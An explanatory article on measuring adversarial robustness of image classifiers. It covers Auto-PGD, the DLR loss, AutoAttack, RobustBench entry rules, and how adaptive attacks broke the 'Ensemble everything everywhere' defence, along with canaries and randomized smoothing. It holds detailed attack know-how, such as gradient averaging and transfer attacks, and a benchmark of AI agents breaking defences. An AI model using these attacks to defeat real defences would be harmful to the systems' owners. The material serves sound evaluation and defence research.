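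1. Start with a step size of 2ε, which can carry a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other.
2. Take a projected gradient step from the current point xᵏ to a trial point z. Then add momentum, which carries over part of the previous movement: xᵏ⁺¹ = P( xᵏ + 0.75 · (z − xᵏ) + 0.25 · (xᵏ − xᵏ⁻¹) ), where P is the same projection as in PGD.
3. At fixed checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Halve it also if the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since.
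4. After halving, restart from the point with the highest loss so far.

With 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first interval lets the attack explore the allowed region, and the shorter later ones let it refine the best point it has found. The attack keeps its original step size at the first checkpoint only if at least 17 of the first 22 steps raised the loss.

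Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks built to resist ℓ∞ changes. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks, but the average improvement was small. The most reliable version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84%, and Auto-PGD left 54.00%. Changing the loss had a much larger effect, lowering the averages to 50.47% for PGD and 48.53% for Auto-PGD.

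### Why cross-entropy fails when scores are large

Write z₁, z₂, … for the class scores, also called logits, and y for the correct class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y. Its gradient with respect to the input is

∇ₓCE = −(1 − p_y) · ∇ₓz_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ · ∇ₓzᵢ

If the network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so the gradient nearly vanishes.

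Suppose there are two classes and the correct one has a score 5 higher than the other. The wrong class then has a probability of about 0.0067, which is enough for a usable gradient. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 doesn't change any prediction, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But the gap is now 500, and the wrong class's probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient and its sign are then exactly zero, so PGD's steps don't change the input.

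Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They divided its scores by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD each time. With the original scores, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had little effect. Dividing the scores made PGD much more effective, although it doesn't change any predictions. The network's accuracy was 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, close to the clean figure of 81.30%, but only 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. The defence's original evaluation had avoided this problem, since its published figure was 43.17%. But a refinement that only made a network more confident could easily look like a robustness gain in a test with cross-entropy PGD.

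The Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss removes the dependence on scale:

DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, and the loss is positive only when the prediction is wrong. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 leaves the loss unchanged, at −200/400 = −0.5.

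AutoAttack uses a version that pushes the picture towards one chosen wrong class t:

targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

The targeted version of the attack tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. This lowers the accuracy of some defences substantially. One network kept 48.41% accuracy under the untargeted version with five restarts but only 35.93% under the targeted one.

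### FAB and Square Attack

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current point, and searches for a nearby point on the other side. AutoAttack counts the result as a success only if the change fits within ε. FAB uses the gradients of the class scores instead of the gradient of a loss, so it can work where the cross-entropy gradient is close to zero.

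Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of a picture, reads the network's scores and keeps the changes that help the attack. It is allowed 5,000 queries per picture. On CIFAR-10 it is usually the weakest of the four attacks, but on MNIST it was the strongest against most networks. It is mainly useful as a check on the other three, because misleading gradients cannot affect it.

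### Counting the worst case for each picture

AutoAttack counts a picture as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. Suppose a network classifies ten clean pictures correctly. One attack breaks pictures 1 to 4 and another breaks pictures 3 to 6:

| | Broken pictures | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First attack | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| Second attack | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| Both together | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 40% |

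The right figure is 40%, because an attacker who can use both methods needs only one of them to work on each picture. Taking the average of the two accuracies, or even the lower one, would give 60%, which is too high.

The attacks run in sequence, each on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. This saves time without changing the result. In the documentation for RobustBench, Croce and colleagues run two of the attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures, 46 of which the network classifies correctly before any attack. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy breaks 19 of the 46, and the DLR version breaks one of the remaining 27. Accuracy falls from 92% to 54% and then to 52%. A simple PGD attack on the same pictures had left accuracy at 58%.

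### When a gain becomes a loss

Four of the CIFAR-10 defences that Croce and Hein tested show how differently the attacks can perform. All figures are percentages of test pictures classified correctly:

| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
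| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.25 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 | 68.70 |
| New loss replacing cross-entropy | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.40 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.40 |

The first row is the method of Mądry and colleagues. It lost only three points in the retest, and the gradient-based attacks gave very similar results. Interpolation training, a later variant, had apparently improved on it by 21.7 points, but was 7.6 points worse under AutoAttack. Slight differences in the two networks' designs may account for part of that gap.

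Against the third defence, the cross-entropy version of the attack failed almost completely, while the DLR version succeeded on every picture. The last defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the network's output jumps abruptly as the input changes. Against this defence, FAB succeeded on no pictures and Square Attack succeeded on the most.

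Across all 49 networks, the DLR version of Auto-PGD was the most dependable of the four attacks. It always came within 12 points of the strongest attack, whereas the cross-entropy version trailed it by as much as 89 points, FAB by 59 and Square Attack by 70. An evaluator who can run only one attack should probably use the DLR version.

### RobustBench and its rules of entry

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, as it did for k-winners-take-all. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had lowered the defence's accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished. This was suspicious because attacks with access to the network's internals should normally do better than attacks without it. Running Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one reduced accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy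 by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks.

To make such failures rarer, RobustBench restricts which networks it accepts:

- **Usable gradients.** The output must have non-zero gradients with respect to the input. Some defences round the input to a few levels, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Attackers can get around this by substituting a smooth approximation for the rounding, but the right approximation depends on the defence.
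- **No randomness.** The same picture must always get the same prediction. Otherwise adversarial accuracy itself needs a new definition, and noisy gradients weaken the standard attacks. Averaging the gradient over many runs helps, but not always enough.
- **No optimisation loop at test time.** Some defences solve a small optimisation problem for each picture before classifying it. Computing gradients through that loop is very difficult or very expensive.

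Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may bias the leaderboard, since randomness can be useful, particularly in methods that prove robustness. They argue that no standard test works reliably on the excluded defences, so listing them would mostly reward defences that make attacks harder to run. The possible bias seems acceptable in exchange for figures that readers can compare, as long as nobody takes exclusion as evidence that a defence is weak.

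Researchers still need adaptive attacks, which they design for a particular defence, because AutoAttack greatly overestimates the robustness of some networks that satisfy all three rules. RobustBench therefore runs its own AutoAttack evaluation of each submitted network, invites outsiders to try stronger attacks, and ranks entries by the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

That last step can change whether a refinement appears to improve robustness. By AutoAttack alone, the most robust CIFAR-10 entry is the 75.28% network that Bunzel used. It was made by adding an operation called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, to an existing network with 73.71% accuracy, for an apparent gain of 1.57 points. An attack that replaced MeanSparse with a smooth approximation when computing gradients lowered accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original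 network. The RobustBench leaderboard shows the same reversal for a second MeanSparse network, whose accuracy fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the 71.07% of the network it was built on.

### The best results so far

In April 2026 the leading CIFAR-10 entry was a WideResNet-94-16, the network that MeanSparse modifies, in its original form. It has 94 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic design. It classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its training used 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's own 50,000. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first.

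The leaderboard's newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so it is missing later results. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues in 2025, reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean pictures. The model is a large vision transformer, a design that divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate. The paper reports a 3.9-point improvement over an earlier leader at 71.07%, but the model's lead over the WideResNet-94-16 is 1.26 points.

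Much of the progress comes from data. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer that scored 56.85% under 40-step PGD when trained only on CIFAR-10 images, and 73.77% when trained on a mixture that was 90% generated images. On the leaderboard, the best entry that lists no extra data, real or synthetic, scores 58.09% under AutoAttack. A new training method that also adds data needs to be compared with a network trained on the same data and tuned just as carefully.

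For ImageNet, the leading entry in May 2026 was a Swin-L, a transformer with roughly 200 million parameters. Its clean accuracy was 78.62%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 59.68%, compared with 59.56% for the second entry. RobustBench tests ImageNet networks on 5,000 images, so that difference is six images.

A much larger network outside the leaderboard did far better. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web and reached 71.0% on the same kind of test. To reduce computation, they did most of the training on shrunken pictures with a one-step attack, then trained briefly on full-size pictures with three-step PGD. Although they trained the network to resist only ℓ∞ changes, it also beat the previous best ℓ∞-trained networks by about 14 points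 under ℓ2 attacks and 13 under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of the changes.

### The same attack in different software

Fixed settings help only if the software implements the attack correctly. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises AttackBench, a benchmark that tests the attacks themselves. It covers 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, gives each attack the same limit on how often it may query the network or compute a gradient, and keeps the best altered image it finds rather than the last.

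AttackBench scores an attack by how close it comes to the best known result. For each network, it plots the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each perturbation budget, then measures the area between this curve and the curve of the attack being scored. A score of 100% means the attack matched the best result at every budget.

On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% for attack quality in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. They also found implementations that crashed or mishandled class labels. These scores don't convert directly into accuracy points, but if one group tested the original network with AdvLib and another tested the refined network with ART, most of the apparent gain could come from the software.

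A simple precaution is to run the attack first on a public network with a known score. If a copy of AutoAttack gives 70% for a network that RobustBench lists at 59.53%, the copy is faulty.

Shortening a test also changes the score. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* saved time by using a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images and leaving out FAB, and its scores were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. It retested the older networks in the same way, so comparisons within the paper are fair. Comparing its new network with the leaderboard's figures would have given that network an unearned advantage of about half a point.

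### Accuracy over a range of budgets

Most of these results come from a single budget, which can hide most of a gain. The small clothing classifiers that Durgule trained are a clear example. Each score is the accuracy under 20-step PGD with three restarts:

| Network | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training at ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
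| Adversarial training at ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Training with the larger budget gains 2.3 points over training with the smaller one when evaluated at ε = 0.1, and 59.9 points at ε = 0.2.

Durgule also examined whether the attack's path could reveal such differences. For 3,000 correctly classified pictures per network, Durgule recorded the loss, the gradient direction and the step at which the prediction first became wrong, mainly at ε = 0.1. The two adversarially trained networks ended with similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The network with the less consistent gradients was the more robust one, which is a reason not to diagnose catastrophic overfitting from poorly aligned gradients alone.

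The evidence is weak for Durgule's conclusion that the step of first failure separates the networks best. At ε = 0.1, about 85% of one network's correctly classified pictures and 89% of the other's survive the attack even with three restarts. The networks barely differ at that budget, so any measure has little to separate, and similar losses are expected. The large difference is at ε = 0.2, where measuring accuracy would show it directly.

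Evaluators can do this by plotting adversarial accuracy against ε for both networks. The curve should start at ε = 0, include the budget used in training, and continue until accuracy reaches zero. It also provides two checks on the attack:

- Accuracy must never rise with ε, because a change that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. Once an attack breaks a picture at some budget, the evaluator should count that picture as broken at every larger budget.
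- On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey. With ten equally common classes, true accuracy can't exceed 10% there. A higher measured figure means that the attack is failing.

Attacks like FAB search for the smallest change to each image that causes a misclassification, so one run can produce the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation budget. Auto-PGD needs a separate run for each budget.

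Cinà and colleagues warn that the area under the curve doesn't allow a fair comparison between networks, because it depends on clean accuracy. Durgule's figures show how misleading it can be. Joining the three points for each network with straight lines and averaging from 0 to 0.2 gives 60.1% and 75.8% for the two adversarially trained networks. The ordinary network gets 22.9%, although it misclassified every picture at both budgets, because the area includes the region under the line from its clean accuracy down to zero. More closely spaced budgets would reduce the error, but a table of both networks' accuracies at each budget is easier to interpret and shows where the gain occurs.

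## The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence, from 62% to 11%

RobustBench does not accept networks that add randomness to their predictions, because standard attacks often overestimate their accuracy. The error can be large, as it was for the defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan published in August 2024 in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Without adversarial training, they reported adversarial accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which would have ranked third and first on the leaderboard. The CIFAR-10 version whose code they released has about 62% accuracy under AutoAttack, but 11% under attacks designed for the defence.

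### How the defence works

The defence first shrinks a 32 × 32 picture to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4, enlarges the copies again and stacks them with the original, so the network receives twelve colour channels instead of three. It also shifts each copy by up to three pixels, adds noise, and slightly alters the contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the tiny involuntary movements of the eye, which give the brain many slightly different views of the same object. An attacker has to find a change that works at several resolutions and under noise that differs every time.

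The defence then collects predictions from inside the network, a 152-layer ResNet. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each layer. When they attacked the final prediction, the classifiers on the last few layers made mistakes, but most of those on earlier layers still identified the original object. An attack on an early layer had little effect on later ones. But each of these attacks targeted a single layer, so the experiments don't show that an attack on all the layers together would fail.

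A procedure called CrossMax combines the layers' scores:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives the class.
3. For each class, take the third-highest result across the layers, and predict the class for which this value is largest.

The inspiration was the Vickrey auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. One wildly confident layer should have little influence on the result. Here is a small example with three layers, using the second-highest value instead of the third. An attack has fooled layer C. Each cell gives the original score and the score after both subtractions:

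| | Dog | Car | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 4 → 0 | 1 → −3 | 0 → −1 |
| Layer B | 3 → 0 | 2 → −1 | 0 → 0 |
| Layer C | 0 → −20 | 20 → 0 | 0 → −17 |
| Average of original scores | 2.3 | 7.7 | 0 |
| CrossMax result | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Averaging gives "car" because of layer C alone, while CrossMax still gives "dog".

### The case for the defence

On CIFAR-10, the multi-resolution input alone gave 41% accuracy under the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised networks. Combining the layers with CrossMax raised this to 53%, and combining three such networks raised it to 72%. Adding a little FGSM training brought it to 78%, compared with 73.71% for the best network on the leaderboard. These figures come from only 128 images, so each has a standard error of about four points.

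The CIFAR-100 result also depends on how correct classifications are counted. AutoAttack's own count, after both of its attacks, was 37.32% for the best network without adversarial training, below the 42.67% of the leading network at the time. The published 48.16% seems to come from classifying the altered pictures again with fresh noise, so a picture that had already fooled the network could still count as correct. The two counts would agree for a network without randomness.

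The most persuasive evidence was the images the network produced. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain grey picture and followed the gradient towards a class such as "apple". An ordinary network produced noise, an adversarially trained one produced vaguely suggestive patterns, and theirs produced an image people could recognise as an apple. When they let the attack change each pixel by up to 128/255, it turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle, and a cloud into a snowy mountain. They proposed that a network whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust.

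Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) took this evidence seriously before they retested the defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The readable pictures suggested that gradients could guide a successful attack, which was a reason to doubt that the defence was masking them. Earlier researchers had also found readable gradients in robust networks.

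### Two tests that would have given warning

The defence's random noise and CrossMax both cause gradient masking. The noise makes the gradient point in a different direction at every step. With CrossMax, an attack that follows the gradient works on only one layer at a time. In the example above, a small change to layer A's or layer C's scores doesn't alter the result for the dog or the car. Only layer B affects them, and a slightly different input can put another layer in its place. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw this as an advantage because the layer the attacker has to target keeps changing. They also looked for accidental gradient masking and thought it very unlikely.

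One experiment in "Ensemble everything everywhere" looks suspicious in hindsight. It combined ten ordinary networks and attacked them at 4/255. Accuracy was 4% without the two subtractions, 22% with them, and 0% with the same subtractions in reverse order, though the networks were identical each time. A change in how the scores are combined could bring a real gain, but masking would produce the same pattern.

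Zhang and colleagues describe two existing tests that would have revealed the problem. The first is a plot of the loss around a picture x:

L( x + a·d₁ + b·d₂ )

Here d₁ points towards a known adversarial example, d₂ is a random direction perpendicular to it, and a and b vary over a grid. For this defence, the surface was covered in spikes. When Zhang and colleagues fixed the random noise, most of the spikes disappeared, although a large dip remained that could trap an attack. Averaging the loss over many draws of noise also helped, revealing a broad, fairly steady slope with small spikes. The plot therefore also suggested how to handle the randomness.

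The second is a unit test, named after the small checks that programmers run on each part of their code. Zimmermann, Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini proposed it in 2022. It tests the attack on a network that is breakable by construction:

1. Replace the last layer of the defended network with a new one that has two output classes.
2. Train the new layer so that every test input has a point within the budget that belongs to the other class. Adjust it so that random guessing rarely finds such a point.
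3. Run the original attack. Since an adversarial example exists for every input, each failure is the attack's fault.

The attack from the defence's original evaluation passed only 60% of the time, which means that it often misses adversarial examples and that its accuracy figures are unreliable. The pass rate can't be used to correct those figures, because the planted examples may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. For the same reason, a pass rate of 100% would not prove that an attack is strong enough.

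### The retest, step by step

Zhang and colleagues built their adaptive attack entirely from known techniques. They trained the defence with its official code and attacked 100 test pictures from each dataset at 8/255. To allow for the noise in the defence, they ran every measurement ten times and averaged the results, which typically varied by two or three points. They also attacked pictures that the network had initially misclassified, since the noise may lead it to classify the same picture correctly the next time.

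| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + transfer from a model without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more averaging, further steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Plain PGD beat AutoAttack by running for 500 steps. Each step follows a noisy gradient, so individual steps are often wrong, but the errors partly cancel over hundreds of steps.

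Zhang and colleagues also used a transfer attack. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the layers' scores, attacked that version, and tested the resulting images on the original defence. The gradient of an average includes every layer, which avoids the masking. The attack is still valid because an image counts as a success only if it fools the network with CrossMax in place. This step lowered adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 21 points. It also worked better than attacking the full defence directly, which is strong evidence that CrossMax had made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

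**Averaging over randomness.** The technical name for this is expectation over transformation. At every step, the attack computes the gradient m times with different noise r₁, …, rₘ and follows the average:

g = (1/m) × Σₖ ∇ₓL( f(x + δ; rₖ), y )

Averaging m gradients divides the noise by the square root of m. Suppose the true slope for one pixel is 0.1, and the random noise in each gradient has a standard deviation of 1. A single gradient then has the right sign only 54% of the time, while an average of 100 has it 84% of the time. In the retest, averaging more than 100 gradients brought no consistent further improvement.

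The last PGD attack used up to 400 steps, with up to 100 gradients per step. It also replaced cross-entropy with a hinge loss, which measures the correct class's lead directly and doesn't shrink toward zero as the network becomes more confident. Together these changes lowered accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by another 16 points. Zhang and colleagues don't say how much each change contributed. The size of each drop in the table also depends on the order in which they added the techniques.

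Schlarmann, Croce and Hein had attacked the defence separately, and the revised paper combines both groups' work. Their version of Auto-PGD, also with transfer and averaging, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.8%. It first allowed perturbations of up to three times the budget, then lowered the limit so that the final picture was within 8/255 of the original. The exact figure is uncertain by several points because it comes from only 100 pictures, but the two rather different attacks gave similar results, some 50 points below AutoAttack's.

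### A bug in the first retest

The first version of the retest, from November 2024, wrongly put the defence's accuracy near zero. Fort (2025) explains the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's output. The program limited changes to 8/255 from the start of each round instead of from the original picture. Fort reran the code and found a largest change of 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255.

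A low score at that size is uninformative, because the attack could turn any picture into uniform grey. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, corrected the attack and published the revised figures in February 2025.

They also now check their work with two independent scripts. The first runs the attack and saves the altered pictures to disk. The second loads them, compares them with the original pictures and tests them on the original defence. A bug in the attack can't carry over into the second script, which needs only a few lines to confirm that no pixel value has changed by more than 8/255. Other researchers can rerun the check without repeating the attack.

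Fort still disputes how weak the defence is. In preliminary tests with correctly bounded attacks, Fort measured accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that predicts from all 54 available layers. That is higher than the retest's 13.6%, but the difference could come from a weaker attack as easily as from a stronger network, and Fort's note gives few details of the attack. Both figures are far below the original 48%.

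Fort also objects that some successful attacks within 8/255 may change what a picture looks like to people. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience an altered house and an altered seascape with a short list of possible classes, and most people chose "road" and "mountain", as the network had. If people make the same mistake, it seems unfair to count it against the network. But the demonstration used only two tiny pictures, and the list restricted people's answers. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their own successful changes were readable and others apparently weren't. To find out how much this matters, someone would have to show people a random sample of the altered pictures, mixed with unaltered ones.

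### Readable gradients do not show robustness

The defence's gradients are as readable as its designers said, but its adversarial accuracy is only about 11%. Readable gradients don't show that a network is robust, even though many robust networks have them. Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier defence, ME-Net, which also had readable gradients and was only modestly robust.

The original paper contains further evidence against the inference. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also produced recognisable pictures by attacking ordinary, undefended classifiers. They built the change to each image as a sum of patterns at many resolutions, and added noise and small shifts during the search. So the form of the attack can make the resulting pictures recognisable even when the network is easy to fool. The defence feeds several resolutions into the network, and its gradients may be readable for much the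 same reason.

The loss plots suggest how readable gradients can coexist with gradient masking. Drawing an apple on a grey background requires large changes to the image, so the search can follow the broad slope of the loss across its small spikes. An attack limited to 8/255 moves only about as far as the spikes are wide, and at that scale the gradient is much less useful. Success with very large perturbations is therefore poor evidence that the same attack works with small ones.

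### The cost of adaptive attacks, and attempts to automate them

One could reasonably object that an adaptive attack depends on the skill and patience of whoever designs it, whereas AutoAttack is the same for everyone. A defence might look strong only because nobody attacked it properly. Adaptive attacks can also take a lot of computation, and the final PGD attack could need 40,000 gradients per image. If an evaluator tests the original network with AutoAttack and the refined one with an adaptive attack, the difference between the scores isn't a fair measure of the gain.

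The last problem can be solved fairly simply by putting equal effort into attacking both networks and reporting the lowest valid accuracy for each. The others are harder, though it helps that successful attacks are easy to check. Anyone can quickly confirm that an altered picture is within the budget and fools the network, however hard it was to find.

That makes the task suitable for automation. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do it, using 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. Research code was difficult to get running, and the team reproduced 46 of the 211 suitable papers with public code. An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 pictures and has to return altered pictures within the budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy.

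The agents worked in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend the attack to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code, completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 teaching examples but did much worse on the real defences. However, it lowered the accuracy of one implementation of k-winners-take-all, a defence whose robustness AutoAttack had overestimated, from 85.0% to 2.0%. The only recorded attack on the ensemble defence lowered its accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%.

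An agent's attempts cost between about $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, far less than a researcher's time. In the later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, also from 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and all the agents together broke 37%. These models are now old, so current agents can probably break more. We shouldn't expect any agent to reach 100%, because the collection includes variants of adversarial training that may well keep more than half of their clean accuracy under any attack.

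Some adaptive attacks need little computation once someone understands the defence. Dummy-class defences give every real class y an extra "dummy" output and train the model to steer attacked images of y towards it. If the dummy output wins, the program reports y. An attack that only tries to push the image out of class y will tend to push it into y's dummy, where the final prediction is still correct.

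Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, attack both outputs together. With K real classes, the dummy for class y is output y + K, and their loss is

α · CE(y) + (1 − α) · CE(y + K), with α = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −c · (z_y − z_{y+K}) ) )

CE is a rescaled cross-entropy loss, z is an output's score, and c controls how sharply the weight shifts towards whichever of the two outputs is ahead. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the dummy classes added to three kinds of adversarial training:

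| Training combined with dummy classes | AutoAttack | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| Consistency adversarial training | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| MART | 50.18% | 39.83% |

The new attack reversed the ranking. It lowered the first network's accuracy more in three steps than AutoAttack does in 4,900. But Yu and colleagues note that designing adaptive attacks often takes a lot of manual effort and insight for each new defence, and their own loss function is useful only against defences with dummy classes.

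### Training-time canaries

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, look for weak points by planting them. They borrowed the idea from privacy research, where auditors add unusual examples to the training data to see how much a model reveals about them. Their audit works as follows:

1. Use a separate network to find the training pictures that seem closest to a wrong class. For each picture, take the correct class's lead m(x) over the runner-up and compute m(x) − ε · ‖∇m(x)‖₁, an estimate of the smallest lead an attack could leave.
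2. Choose the 1% of pictures with the lowest values and relabel them as the runner-up class. These are the canaries.
3. Train the defended network on the altered dataset.
4. Keep the canaries for which the network has learned the wrong label, and use 20-step PGD to push them back to their true class.

With ordinary PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the network learned the false labels of 67% of the canaries. With a budget of 8/255, the attack restored the true label for 91% of those learned canaries, while a conventional attack succeeded on only 37% of correctly classified test pictures. With a budget of 4/255, the attack on the canaries still restored the true label for 61% of them. On a network trained with TRADES, another form of adversarial training, it restored 64% at 8/255, although that network's ordinary adversarial accuracy was within two points of the first network's.

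It's unclear how much this reveals about a network trained on correct labels. A canary's false label conflicts with the rest of the data, so one would expect a small perturbation to undo it. One network also learned 67% of its canaries and the other 98%, which makes their recovery rates difficult to compare. And because the audit relies on PGD, gradient masking could make a weak defence look strong here too. Canaries may help find fragile regions, but they can't replace an adaptive attack.

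### Certified accuracy

Certification avoids the dependence on the attacker's skill by proving a lower bound. Randomized smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave it in 2019, works with any classifier f. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and predicts the most common class. If f returns that class with probability at least p, where p is above ½, then no change with an ℓ2 size below

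R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed prediction. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. In the worst case, the classes meet at a flat boundary and the attacker moves straight towards it. A change of size r then lowers the probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches ½ exactly when r = R. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

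Certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of test images that the smoothed network classifies correctly with a radius at least that large. It is a lower bound on the smoothed network's adversarial accuracy and doesn't apply to f without the noise.

The main drawback is the number of predictions required, because the program has to estimate p from samples. If all n noisy copies get the same class, p is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. For σ = 0.25, this limits the radius to 0.38 with 100 copies, 0.62 with 1,000 and 0.95 with 100,000. The ensemble defence needs only one pass through the network.

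Smoothing with Gaussian noise is also poorly suited to the ℓ∞ budget in most of these tests. Covering that budget on CIFAR-10 means certifying an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.25, that would require about four trillion noisy copies of an image, all with the same prediction. More noise would make the radius easier to certify but the images harder to classify. Even at σ = 0.25, Jung and Szyller's smoothed network had a clean accuracy of 74.41%, compared with 84.22% for a network of the same design adversarially trained with PGD.

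They also tried their canaries on this network. The guarantee was very weak for canaries, whose average certified radius was 0.061, compared with 0.449 for ordinary pictures. But it held, as no attack restored a canary's true label within its certified radius.

Certified accuracy can also settle whether a refinement helped, which two attack results cannot. Suppose an attack shows that the original network's adversarial accuracy is at most 40%, and a certificate shows that the refined network's is at least 50% on the same pictures with the same norm and budget. Apart from the certificate's small chance of error, the true gain is then at least ten percentage points, and a stronger attack on either network could not bring it below that.

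## Improved adversarial training against a well-tuned baseline

A certificate can show that a gain is real, but not what caused it. The LIME-guided network had no control trained without LIME, and even a control is of little use if researchers train it less carefully than the refined network. Adversarial training is unusually sensitive to how long it runs and to settings that papers often report only in an appendix. Differences in training time and settings have produced gains of several points that appeared to come from new methods.

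### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with PGD adversarial training and tracked its test accuracy under 10-step PGD. The learning rate started at 0.1, then dropped to 0.01 at epoch 100 and to 0.001 at epoch 150.

Adversarial accuracy on the test images reached 56.8% shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as adversarial accuracy on the training images kept rising. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. It can't be detected from clean test accuracy, which rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%.

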